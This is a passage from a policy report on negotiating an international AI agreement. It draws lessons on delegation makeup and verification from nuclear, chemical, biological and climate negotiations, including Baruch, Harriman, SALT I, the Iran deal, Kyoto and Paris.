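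The model's most important omission is the loss of secrecy, since it includes only the resources that monitoring uses. Doubling those resources rules out an agreement from the start, so a loss of secrecy worth as much as them would too. The leader's threat to restart may also be hard to believe. If Gan uses the much higher catastrophe risks from the underlying scenario, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting, even after catching the follower cheating. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

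The general mechanism is more convincing than any of these dates. It depends on computing power growing during the pause, so an agreement that also limited new chips should last longer. But the parties would then have to negotiate and verify that limit too.

### Who has to take part, and when

None of these proposals specifies a delegation, but the checks that they describe require particular kinds of people.

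| Commitment | Whom the delegation needs | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing model tests | Government testers and company staff | Whether the tested model is the one in use |
| Declaring and counting chips | Data-center engineers and intelligence officers | Whether the declared total is plausible |
| Capping training runs | Chip-security and machine-learning engineers, and staff from companies that run data centers | Whether inspectors could recognize a forbidden run |
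| Restricting research | AI researchers, lawyers and security officials | Whom to interview, about what, and with what protection |
| Pausing development | All of these, and someone who can speak for the leader | How quickly the country could respond to cheating |

Engineers and intelligence officers are most useful before anyone proposes a limit. Intelligence officers can estimate what foreign inspectors might learn on a visit and what their own country could detect without inspectors, as spies did with battleships. Engineers can then look for checks that would fill the remaining gap. A negotiator who agrees on a number first may find that nobody can verify it on acceptable terms. Arguments over inspection delayed the 1987 missile treaty in its last stages, after negotiators had settled the limits.

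If the agreement depends on new devices, engineers from both countries need to start work much earlier. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rivals to trust a device. They can examine an existing design, create one together, or combine parts from each side so that neither has to trust all of them. Creating one together forces each side to justify its choices, which makes it harder to hide a weakness. This precaution is reasonable because people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. The engineers would also have to agree on how to check the finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one device from a tampered batch of 1,000.

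Company staff should join when the talks cover particular sites, because they know which secrets an inspector might see. They could also rehearse an inspection before their government offers one. An independent engineer should check their claims about what the company would lose from an inspection. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military had resisted inspections more to hide bureaucracy and incompetence than to protect real strength.

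Restrictions on research need the most help from companies, because many experiments use too little computing power for outsiders to notice. Scher's 28 suggestions include interviews with researchers and full-time auditors inside companies. Both have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a site's staff, and the United States has stationed inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. A researcher's own government could oversee the interview to guard against misconduct, so lawyers would have to settle who could attend and which questions were off limits.

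Intelligence officers should advise the delegation but stay out of the inspection teams. Iraq had good reason to think that some inspectors were working for the CIA, and a similar suspicion could end an AI agreement. A third-party inspector may help, but only if both sides believe that it is impartial and that neither has infiltrated it.

The lead negotiator needs to understand which secrets the country could reveal without too much harm, but doesn't need to be able to design a sensor. States can narrow the gap between expertise and authority by giving a senior scientist real authority beside the chief diplomat, as the United States and Iran did with Ernest Moniz and Ali Akbar Salehi. In the illustrative case where cheating gains 60, an engineer who reduced the harm from revealing secrets from 15 to 10 would make an agreement possible. A tougher or more charming negotiator could not, because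 with the harm at 15 an agreement would produce no gains to divide.

Some of the technical staff have to stay on after the signing. In Gan's example, inspectors who take ten months to discover a breach are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when a follower that restarts needs only 8.6 months to catch up. The parties would need to tighten the detection standard before then, and the people who understand why may already have gone back to their laboratories.

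## Negotiators in nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

Governments have negotiated over weapons of mass destruction since 1946, and archives and memoirs now show fairly well why they chose particular negotiators. These negotiators often changed the terms of an agreement. It is much harder to find a case in which sending someone else would have turned failure into success, partly because leaders who wanted a deal also tended to send better negotiators.

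| Nuclear talks | American negotiators | Their counterparts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN atomic energy talks, 1946 | Bernard Baruch | Andrei Gromyko | No agreement |
| Test ban, 1963 | Averell Harriman | Nikita Khrushchev, Gromyko | Treaty within weeks |
| SALT I, 1969–72 | Gerard Smith; Henry Kissinger | Vladimir Semenov; Anatoly Dobrynin | Treaty on defenses, temporary limits on missiles |
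| Missiles in Europe, 1982 | Paul Nitze | Yuli Kvitsinsky | Both capitals rejected the package |
| Iran, 2013–15 | John Kerry, Ernest Moniz | Javad Zarif, Ali Akbar Salehi | Agreement, which Washington left in 2018 |

### Bernard Baruch and the atomic bomb

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy. A group of State Department consultants drafted an American plan for the commission. Their main technical expert was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos laboratory. The plan, known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials in charge, proposed an international authority that would mine all the world's uranium and do all the dangerous atomic work. Countries would keep only safer activities, such as running power plants.

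President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to negotiate. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, attributes the choice mainly to respect for Baruch's political judgment. The chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing, once Baruch had assured the committee in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards. Truman had therefore made progress toward Senate approval of a treaty before one was negotiated.

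The scientists then lost much of their influence. Baruch filled the delegation with friends from banking and industry, and the consultants declined to stay on, partly so they could criticize his policies. Oppenheimer couldn't easily go around Baruch to the president. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Truman disliked Oppenheimer from their first private meeting, later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy.

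Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. Under the Baruch Plan, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no country could veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its uranium as a first step, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Private companies would do the mining and refining. Historians disagree about how much these terms changed the original report. According to a US Energy Department history, enforcement was the only major change, while Zaidi and Dafoe consider the new plan distinctly more hawkish and friendlier to business.

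The veto became the main dispute, although it probably mattered little. Acheson and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the rest would have to decide whether to go to war, regardless of the UN's voting rules. French, Dutch and Australian delegates tried to shift the discussion to technical subjects, but the Americans kept returning to the veto. Baruch had told the public that it was essential, which left little room to compromise.

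A different negotiator could have avoided that quarrel, but probably wouldn't have got a treaty. Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko, the Soviet negotiator, reflected forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet position moved a little in November 1946, when Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. But the paper warns against concluding that he thought an agreement possible or desirable, since he also wanted to deny Washington any political benefit from its monopoly on the bomb.

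The scientists' version also had serious problems. It too would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the last stage, the feature *Pravda* singled out in its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan. It also relied on Oppenheimer's idea of "denaturing" uranium and plutonium so that power plants could use them but bomb makers couldn't. Other scientists objected as soon as the report came out, and denaturing turned out not to work. Keeping the experts in charge would have helped with only some of the mistakes.

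Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes pushed strongly toward it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Stalin had a 5 percent chance of accepting even a fair plan, and a better negotiator would have raised the chance of Washington offering one from 20 to 80 percent. The chance of a treaty would then have risen only from 1 to 4 percent.

Whether Baruch did badly also depends on what the Americans wanted. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. By that standard the result was good, because the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman praised Baruch's "skill and patience" in a letter accepting his resignation, but wrote in his memoirs that Baruch had wanted public recognition.

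### Averell Harriman in Moscow

In early 1963 the United States wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, with seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviets would accept two or three. The American negotiator was William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency. A former official told the broadcaster WGBH that Foster "didn't budge from his instructions". Earlier talks in Geneva had ended after 353 meetings, according to TIME. Averell Harriman went to Moscow in July, and the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty 21 days after the talks opened, according to ADST (2016), which collects diplomats' recollections.

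The choice of Harriman is the best-known example of a government using an appointment as a signal. He had been ambassador in Moscow during the Second World War and had dealt with Soviet leaders ever since. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, recalled someone from the Soviet embassy saying that choosing him showed the Americans were serious.

The Americans were less confident than the signal implied. *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes a planning meeting on 13 June. Kennedy had by then chosen Harriman, though officials had also considered John McCloy, a banker with experience of disarmament talks. Harriman told the meeting that if they expected the Soviets to refuse, they should either stay at home or treat the trip as propaganda. Others were even more pessimistic about what a partial ban could achieve.

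The biggest change before the talks was in their subject. On 2 July Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so the dispute over inspections no longer prevented an agreement. At a meeting on 15 July he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that meeting quotes Harriman's report that there was "obviously no use arguing" the point. Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, accepted the partial ban as a first step. Foster could probably have accepted it too, since the Western governments had long favored a partial ban as an alternative to a complete one.

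Khrushchev had his own reasons to settle. Harriman told reporters afterward that Khrushchev wanted to show the Chinese communists that coexistence with the West could "produce some results", according to a story republished by Real Time 1960s. The Cuban missile crisis nine months earlier had also frightened both governments. Another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records that Khrushchev gave Kennedy some of the credit and praised Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June when he spoke to Harriman.

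Harriman did affect the details. He gave up an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Soviets disliked, and got a clause that let countries withdraw. He also kept the treaty separate from a nonaggression pact that Khrushchev wanted and that would have alarmed West Germany. But when Kennedy had him ask whether Moscow would help restrain China's nuclear program, he made no progress. Once both leaders wanted a treaty, sending Harriman probably made the talks quicker and the treaty somewhat better.

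### Two channels for SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969. Gerard Smith, Foster's successor at the arms control agency, led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. The delegations could not agree on whether to limit only missile defenses or the missiles too. On 9 January 1971 President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, raised the question privately with the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin.

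Nixon and Kissinger didn't tell Smith or other senior officials about the back-channel talks. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* attributes the secrecy to leaks from the official talks and a wish to avoid the usual consultation between agencies. Nixon also distrusted Smith, his own chief negotiator. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* reproduces a taped conversation in which Nixon asked about him, "Whose side is he on?"

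The private channel was faster. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would negotiate a treaty on missile defenses together with some limits on offensive weapons. PIR Center (2024), a Russian research organization, notes that even this agreement took a year and a half of talks. Kissinger could speak for Nixon and deal with other subjects at the same time. According to a colleague's memoir cited in the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, Kissinger also planned to settle the status of Berlin through Dobrynin.

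The two channels soon interfered with each other. Moscow told Semenov about the private talks, and Semenov tried to get better terms from Smith, who was badly placed to negotiate because he didn't know what Kissinger had already offered. In a telephone call on 11 May, Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that "our channel is not working properly", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

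Submarines caused the most trouble. Smith later complained that Kissinger, without consulting the delegation, had told Dobrynin in early 1971 that a freeze could include or exclude submarine missiles. The Pentagon wanted them included, and to get them back in, Kissinger accepted a high Soviet ceiling in April 1972 of 62 modern submarines with 950 missiles, compared with 44 and 710 for the United States. The Soviets would have to retire older missiles as they built up to that ceiling, so the number of submarines they started with mattered a great deal.

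Five days before the signing, the two sides still disagreed on the baseline number of Soviet submarines. The Soviets said 48. Kissinger (1972), in a *Backchannel Message* to Smith, insisted on 41 to 43, "which corresponds to real situation". Accepting the Soviet figure would have given them five to seven submarines without retiring anything. Smith sent back technical advice on another part of the submarine terms and said that, in the time available, "this is best I can suggest". The final text used a baseline of 740 missiles instead.

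Kissinger had a reasonable defense. The Soviets were building submarines quickly and the Americans had none ready to build, so any ceiling restrained mainly the Soviets. He also had better access to Soviet thinking than Smith did. On 17 May Dobrynin had given him the text of the Soviet delegation's instructions, which Kissinger passed to Smith. But the experts could have told him in 1971 that submarines mattered, and he didn't ask them. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger recalls helping to design his own instructions and mentions that Nixon wasn't interested in SALT's technical details. So Nixon, the only person who could overrule Kissinger, wasn't checking his work on those details.

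The Soviet side had a different expertise problem, because Semenov was apparently learning about his own country's forces from the Americans. John Newhouse reported in *Cold Dawn*, a 1973 history of the talks, that General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians.

The back channel probably doesn't explain why there was an agreement. By 1972 the two arsenals were roughly comparable, missile defenses were expensive and worked badly, and Congress had nearly cancelled the American system. Both leaders also wanted a successful summit. Smith's delegation might well have reached a similar treaty later, with fewer mistakes, though perhaps not before the 1972 election.

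### The walk in the woods

Paul Nitze had served on Smith's delegation and become one of the fiercest critics of later arms agreements. In 1981 President Reagan put him in charge of talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Reagan's official position was that the United States would deploy none if the Soviets scrapped all of theirs. On 16 July 1982 Nitze and the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a different proposal while walking in the Jura mountains near Geneva.

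Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. This would give the Soviets 225 warheads, with three on each SS-20 missile, and the Americans 300 cruise missiles, with four on each launcher. In return, the Americans would give up the Pershing II, a much faster missile that particularly worried Moscow. The Soviets would also freeze their SS-20s in Asia at 90.

Neither man had permission to agree to this. The Pentagon objected to giving up the Pershing while the Soviets kept some of their own fast missiles, and Reagan sided with the Pentagon. When Nitze said the Soviets would never accept the official American position, Reagan reportedly told him to say that he worked for "one tough son of a bitch". Moscow rejected the package too.

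Nitze was about as credible a hawk as Washington had, but his support couldn't save a deal that the president didn't want. He was still useful, because he and Kvitsinsky found terms that their governments had failed to find. It is less clear whether the governments were wrong to refuse those terms. The Soviets walked out of the talks in 1983 when the American missiles began to arrive, but in 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate all their missiles of this kind. That was a much better result than the 1982 package, but it depended on Mikhail Gorbachev coming to power, which nobody could have counted on.

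### Two physicists and the Iran deal

By early 2015 Iran and six world powers had been negotiating for over a year on the basis of an interim agreement. Foreign ministers and diplomats led the talks, but much of the remaining disagreement was about engineering. Iran then sent Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran its atomic energy organization and had a doctorate in nuclear engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No American at the table matched him in both rank and knowledge, so the White House sent Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, who had taught physics at the same university.

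Moniz and Salehi joined the talks in February, and the parties announced a framework on 2 April. The two men worked on how many centrifuges Iran could run, how much enriched uranium it could keep, what research it could do on more advanced centrifuges, and how to rebuild the Arak reactor so that it would produce far less plutonium. The limits on centrifuges and uranium depended on each other. The Americans wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, and Iran could meet that target with more centrifuges and less stored uranium, or the reverse. The final agreement in July allowed 5,060 working centrifuges at the main enrichment plant and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

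Moniz could have the American nuclear laboratories check a proposal overnight, and as a cabinet member he could tell the president whether it was good enough. Most delegations give these two jobs to different people. He then defended the agreement before Congress, where his technical standing probably persuaded members more than another diplomat's assurances would have.

The physicists, Moniz and Salehi, joined late, after years of sanctions, the election of a president who wanted a deal, and secret talks in Oman had brought the parties most of the way to an agreement. They settled the technical questions quickly and well, but the evidence doesn't show that there would have been no deal without them.

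Sound technical design did not protect the Iran nuclear agreement from politics. The United States left in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

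### Chemical companies and drug companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, lets inspectors into ordinary chemical plants. The industry's American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, nevertheless advised negotiators from the 1980s on, and Will Carpenter of Monsanto led much of the work. Companies helped to write the reporting rules, opened plants for trial inspections and worked out ways to show inspectors what they needed without revealing trade secrets. The association then lobbied for the treaty in the Senate, which approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

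Drug companies took nearly the opposite position on biological weapons. The 1972 convention that bans these weapons has no inspection system, and governments spent 1995 to 2001 negotiating a protocol to add one. The American drug makers' association objected strongly to routine visits, which it feared would expose valuable research. The talks collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the whole draft in July 2001. He argued that it would endanger security and business secrets without catching cheats.

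Chemical companies had more reason than drug companies to help with arms control. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, so American firms stood to lose sales if the Senate rejected it. They also wanted the public to stop associating them with poison gas. Drug companies faced no comparable penalty and had more to lose from inspections, because a single strain of microbe might hold a company's most valuable secret. Inspections would also have proved less than at chemical plants, since a small laboratory can clean up before inspectors arrive.

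The American government also had its own doubts. The new Bush administration disliked several multilateral treaties, and the Pentagon wanted to protect its biodefense research. The government might have made the same decision even with drug companies' support, but their opposition made the decision easier.

Like the drug companies, AI developers could lose valuable information in an inspection, since a rival that copied a model's weights would have the product itself. The chemical case suggests that governments could, early on, hold trial inspections so that companies can find out which fears are justified, and offer trade benefits to countries that join.

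### Whether individual diplomats make a difference

These cases can't show how much the choice of negotiator matters in general. They are few, people remember them because they were dramatic, and leaders didn't choose the negotiators at random. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this non-random choice can be. In 50 of 100 negotiations, the leader is serious about a deal. Serious leaders usually send a famous envoy and others usually don't, but the envoy has no effect on the outcome.

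| Leader and envoy (illustrative) | Negotiations | Chance of a deal | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, famous envoy | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Serious, ordinary envoy | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Not serious, famous envoy | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Not serious, ordinary envoy | 40 | 10% | 4 |

Famous envoys such as Harriman reach deals half the time, and ordinary ones a fifth of the time. The leaders' intentions explain the entire difference, but a historian who compared only the two rates would wrongly conclude that sending a famous envoy makes a deal more likely.

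In *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, Malis (2021) estimated what happens when an American embassy temporarily loses its ambassador, using data on most of the world from 1960 to 2014. The State Department normally rotates ambassadors every three years, and an arrival three years earlier raises the chance of a turnover by about 25 percentage points. Malis used these scheduled changes because their timing is unlikely to be related to that year's disputes.

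Turnovers increased the risk of a militarized dispute with the United States by 2.2 percentage points. This is a large increase, since such disputes, which include threats and shows of force, began in only about 1 percent of the years without a turnover. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a little over 4 points. Turnovers also cut American exports to the affected country by about 10 percent. The results came mainly from turnovers of career diplomats, not political appointees.

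Lincoln (2025) also found that vacant ambassadorships disrupted trade until someone filled them, using monthly data on 172 countries and changes of president instead of the rotation schedule. One reason may be that the acting officials who stand in for ambassadors are much less likely to get a meeting or a call with the president, who also signs fewer agreements with the countries concerned (Malis 2023).

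Still, these studies compare having an ambassador with not having one, so they provide little evidence on whether Harriman would have done better than McCloy. A study summarized in Good Authority found that American diplomats differ dramatically in their views on the value of international cooperation. *Individuals, Disaggregation of the State, and Negotiation Tactics* (2024) reports that individual negotiators for the European Union often choose the tactics themselves, despite the layers of bureaucracy above them. But neither finding shows that a different diplomat would have reached a different agreement.

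Laboratory findings are inconsistent on whether personality affects how well people negotiate. The Program on Negotiation's *individual differences in negotiation* describes an experiment in which differences between people, including personality, accounted for 49 percent of the variation in how well they did. But *Who Makes An Effective Negotiator* (2017) describes "decades of null and inconsistent findings" in the field. The experiments also differ from arms control talks because participants bargain for themselves or from a short briefing, and no president can overrule them.

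The size and experience of an embassy's staff seem to matter more when the president has less time for foreign policy. *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation* (Malis and Thrall, 2025) examines more than 5,000 agreements that the United States signed with individual countries between 1989 and 2016. Larger and more experienced embassy staffs had a greater effect on the number of agreements when a president was running for reelection. At those times, a moderately larger staff raised the rate of signing by about 18 percentage points, from a norm of about 0.52 agreements per country every half-year.

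Most of those agreements were routine. Trump and Xi are paying attention to the large questions about AI, so their negotiators' own preferences should matter less than an ordinary ambassador's. The officials who later work out the details, such as what counts as an incident, will probably have more freedom.

### How AI differs from warheads

Baruch could promise to hand over American bombs because the government owned them. Zaidi and Dafoe list private development first among the ways AI differs from early nuclear technology. This difference makes the chemical and biological talks a better guide than the nuclear ones to who needs to take part in AI negotiations. AI is also far more valuable commercially than nuclear technology was in the 1940s, so the companies have more to protect.

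Nuclear negotiators also had an easier time explaining the danger, because everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. The accidents that worry AI researchers are harder to picture and depend more on theory, so it matters more that negotiators can judge technical claims and that their leaders trust them.

Another difference is that a country can have enough nuclear weapons. Once it can survive an attack and retaliate, more warheads add little, which helped Moscow and Washington accept limits in 1972. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would similarly add little. A government that expects each advance to bring a further advantage will find any limit harder to accept, and a well-chosen envoy can do little to change that.

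Some differences are more encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did in 1946, and that their interests are less directly opposed. American and Chinese researchers also read each other's papers, whereas Churchill thought Niels Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for wanting to discuss the bomb with the Soviets.

But the same openness makes it harder to delay. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that the key ideas would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's, leaving the leader little time for safety work before rivals caught up. Kissinger and Smith could argue for days over five to seven submarines because submarines took years to build and would still be in service when the talks ended. A limit on AI models could be out of date by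 the time experts had checked it, which is another reason to bring experts in earlier than Moniz and Salehi were.

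## Negotiators in the climate and ozone talks

The UN climate talks have published lists of participants since they began in 1991, so researchers can study thousands of ordinary negotiators as well as a few famous ones. The ozone talks of the 1980s are a useful comparison because many of the same governments faced a similar problem and mostly solved it. In both sets of talks, negotiators and chairs seem to have affected the wording and timing of agreements more than whether governments wanted them.

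### Who attends

Blinova, Emuru and Bagozzi (2024), in *Individual attendance data for over 30 years of international climate change talks*, turned the attendance lists into a dataset. According to *Behind success or failure*, it covers the annual Conferences of the Parties (COPs) and the talks that preceded them, and gives attendees' names, job titles and organizations. Researchers can use it to trace who returns each year. Turnover varies a lot between countries. Xie Zhenhua was China's lead negotiator for most of the time between 2007 and 2023, while the United States has usually changed its envoy when a new president took office.

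The table shows who went to COP29 in Baku, using the official count from UNFCCC (2024), the secretariat of the UN climate convention.

| Group at COP29 | People |
|---|---|
| Delegations of 193 parties | 14,074 |
| Governments' "overflow" participants, outside their core delegations | 12,784 |
| 1,776 nongovernmental organizations | 8,356 |
| UN bodies and other international organizations | 2,914 |

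The average core delegation had 73 people, but Nicaragua sent two and Armenia none. In *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025) estimate that a country needs at least 15 delegates to take part fully, because so many meetings happen at once. More than half of all countries have sent 15 or fewer at least once since 2015. The United States, Afghanistan, Myanmar and San Marino registered nobody for COP30 in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30*.

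In *National Delegations to UNFCCC Conferences of the Parties*, Skovgaard and Gallant (2015) looked at which ministries twelve countries' delegates came from at five COPs. Environment ministries supplied the most people, followed by foreign ministries. Delegations grew over the years, but the ministries' shares changed little.

Businesses and campaigners attend in large numbers too. In a preliminary count, one campaign group identified at least 1,773 fossil fuel lobbyists in Baku, more than all but the largest national delegations, according to Inside Climate News' *The Fossil Fuel Industry Continues to Exert Undue Influence Over COP29*. The total depends on whom the group counts as a lobbyist. Governments can also put executives or campaigners on their delegations, so a person's badge doesn't always show whose interests they represent.

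### Whether bigger delegations do better

A large delegation can attend more meetings, but it is hard to show that this gets a country better terms. The main problem, as with famous envoys in arms control, is that a government that cares a lot about a conference sends more people to it and also bargains harder. Skovgaard and Gallant saw a sign of this at Copenhagen in 2009, when ministries that usually send no one sent delegates because the meeting was widely expected to be decisive. *Which Countries Send More Delegates to Climate Change Conferences?* accordingly treats delegation size as something to explain.

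Size is also a crude measure of a delegation's ability, as Tarlea, Castro and Michaelowa argue in *Who sits at the table?*. They are building a database that also covers the smaller meetings between COPs. Five people who have followed one subject for ten years may achieve more than 50 newcomers. But experience has the same problem as size, because governments that take the talks seriously are more likely to keep experienced people.

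A better test would use delegations that shrank for reasons unrelated to the talks. COP30 might provide one, because hotel prices in Belém were so high that Brazil offered poor countries free cabins on cruise ships. Researchers could compare countries that cut their delegations over the cost with similar countries that didn't. But a few missing delegates would probably have too small an effect to detect on a text that nearly 200 governments must accept.

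### How small delegations cope

A UN trust fund pays for two delegates from each eligible country, or three from the poorest countries and small island states, according to Oxford Climate Policy's *Procedural justice and (in-) equitable participation in climate negotiations*. Klöck and colleagues consider 15 delegates necessary.

Blocs such as the Alliance of Small Island States help more, because each member can follow a few subjects and report back to the others. Members also share outside lawyers and scientists, some of whom work for several countries for decades and know the texts better than most ministers. The islands and their allies got the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement, although many larger countries had been content with 2°C.

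But a bloc's position is a compromise, and Oxford Climate Policy points out that it may be far from what a particular member wants. At COP31 in 2026, some island states and some of the poorest countries joined the European Union in demanding a reference to fossil fuels, while other members of the same blocs lobbied against it.

AI tools designed for small delegations have also been available since 2025. One, NegotiateCOP, helps delegates work through hundreds of official documents. It could help a two-person delegation that receives a long draft at midnight and must respond by morning. But it can't attend meetings or make allies, and large delegations can use AI too. As with AI go-betweens, delegates must trust it with their government's concerns. There is no good evidence yet on whether such tools change results.

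### Kyoto and the Senate

On 25 July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on a climate treaty, the US Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It urged the president not to sign a treaty that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries took on specific commitments in the same period. It also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

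The first condition was almost impossible to meet, because governments including the United States had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that this round of talks would add no new commitments for developing countries. China and India had no intention of giving up that exemption. In Putnam's terms, there was no overlap between what the Senate would ratify and what developing countries would accept.

American negotiators agreed to a treaty anyway. They first offered to return US emissions to their 1990 level. Vice President Al Gore then flew to Kyoto and told the delegation to show "increased negotiating flexibility", and it accepted a cut to 7 percent below that level by 2008–12. In return, it got much of what it wanted on how countries could meet their targets, including the right to trade emission permits between countries. Developing countries took on no new limits.

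The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998, but Bill Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. This left the other countries with a treaty they had partly designed to suit the Americans. The European Union, which had been skeptical of permit trading, later built its own climate policy around it.

The negotiators knew the Senate's position before they started, so this wasn't quite an involuntary defection. The administration said it would first seek "meaningful participation" from developing countries, so it may have hoped to fix the problem later. It may also have preferred a treaty it couldn't ratify to being blamed for having none. A more skillful American negotiator might have got better terms in Kyoto, but would still have needed China or the Senate to change its mind.

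### From Copenhagen to Paris

The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 was supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. On its second day, *The Guardian* published a draft that the Danish hosts had shown to only a few governments. Developing countries were furious, partly because the text seemed to weaken the distinction between their duties and those of rich countries. A week later, the Danish prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who had little experience of UN procedure, replaced Connie Hedegaard as chair.

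Barack Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of a short accord on the last evening. When Rasmussen presented it to the full conference, a few countries, including Venezuela, Bolivia and Sudan, objected to a text that others had written without them. The climate talks work by consensus, so the conference only "took note" of the accord.

A year later in Cancún, governments adopted much of the same content. The Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, had consulted widely and avoided secret drafts. When Bolivia objected at the end, she ruled that consensus didn't give one country a veto, and delegates applauded. This is some of the best evidence that a chair can affect the outcome, since the content and most of the governments were the same. But governments had also had a year to get used to the accord, and few wanted a second failure.

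France planned the 2015 Paris climate conference with the 2009 Copenhagen conference in mind. Its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, chaired the conference, and its climate ambassador, Laurence Tubiana, spent more than a year visiting governments to learn what they could accept. France invited heads of government to the opening rather than the end, so that they could instruct their negotiators and then leave.

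The trust France had built up helped in the last hours of the talks. American lawyers noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, where earlier drafts had said "should". A legally binding target might have required the Senate's approval, which Obama had no chance of getting. The secretariat read out the change to "should" among a list of minor corrections, and Fabius brought down the gavel before anyone could object. If delegates had suspected France of favoring the Americans, the correction could have led them to reopen the whole text.

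The Paris Agreement was also easier to accept than what governments had attempted in Copenhagen, because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Good chairing probably helped the talks end smoothly rather than messily, but governments had already eased the hardest problem by agreeing not to negotiate one another's cuts.

### Todd Stern and Xie Zhenhua

Much of the groundwork for the Paris Agreement came from talks between the American climate envoy, Todd Stern, and Xie Zhenhua, then a senior official in China's state planning agency. They had clashed in Copenhagen but met often over the next few years and came to know each other's negotiating limits well.

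In November 2014, Obama and Xi Jinping announced national targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent from their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two governments also agreed on a phrase about each country's duties, "in light of different national circumstances", which softened the old division between rich and poor countries. Experienced envoys are good at finding wording like this, which both governments could defend at home. Negotiators used the phrase in Lima a month later and then in the Paris Agreement.

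But China's interests had changed a lot since 2009. Severe smog in Beijing had made coal a political problem, economic growth was slowing, and Chinese companies had become the world's largest makers of solar panels. Obama had begun using existing law to regulate power plants, so he could promise emissions cuts without a new act of Congress. Even two envoys who disliked each other might have reached some agreement in those conditions.

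What happened later helps to separate the two explanations.

| Year | Personal ties | What the leaders wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Stern gone, Xie still in place | Trump opposed the Paris Agreement | The channel lapsed |
| 2021 | Xie and John Kerry, who knew each other well | Both wanted progress | Joint declaration in Glasgow |
| August 2022 | Unchanged | Beijing was angry over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China suspended the talks |
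| 2023 | Unchanged | Both wanted calmer relations | New joint statement before COP28 |

Each time, the result followed what the leaders wanted. The friendship between Xie and Kerry did not prevent the suspension of the talks in 2022, though it probably helped them restart sooner. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng might likewise restore the AI dialogue quickly after a quarrel over chips, but only once their presidents wanted it back.

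### Two countries in charge at COP31

In November 2026, COP31 met in Antalya with its leadership divided between Turkey and Australia, which had both wanted to host it. By one count, 23 of the 28 countries in their regional group supported Australia, according to The Global Observatory's *Whose COP Is It Anyway?* (2026), but the group had to decide unanimously and Turkey wouldn't withdraw. If the deadlock had continued, the conference would have gone to Bonn, where the secretariat is based. Australia had promised Pacific island states a prominent role, so it probably had more to lose from a move to Bonn than Turkey did, which put Turkey in the stronger position.

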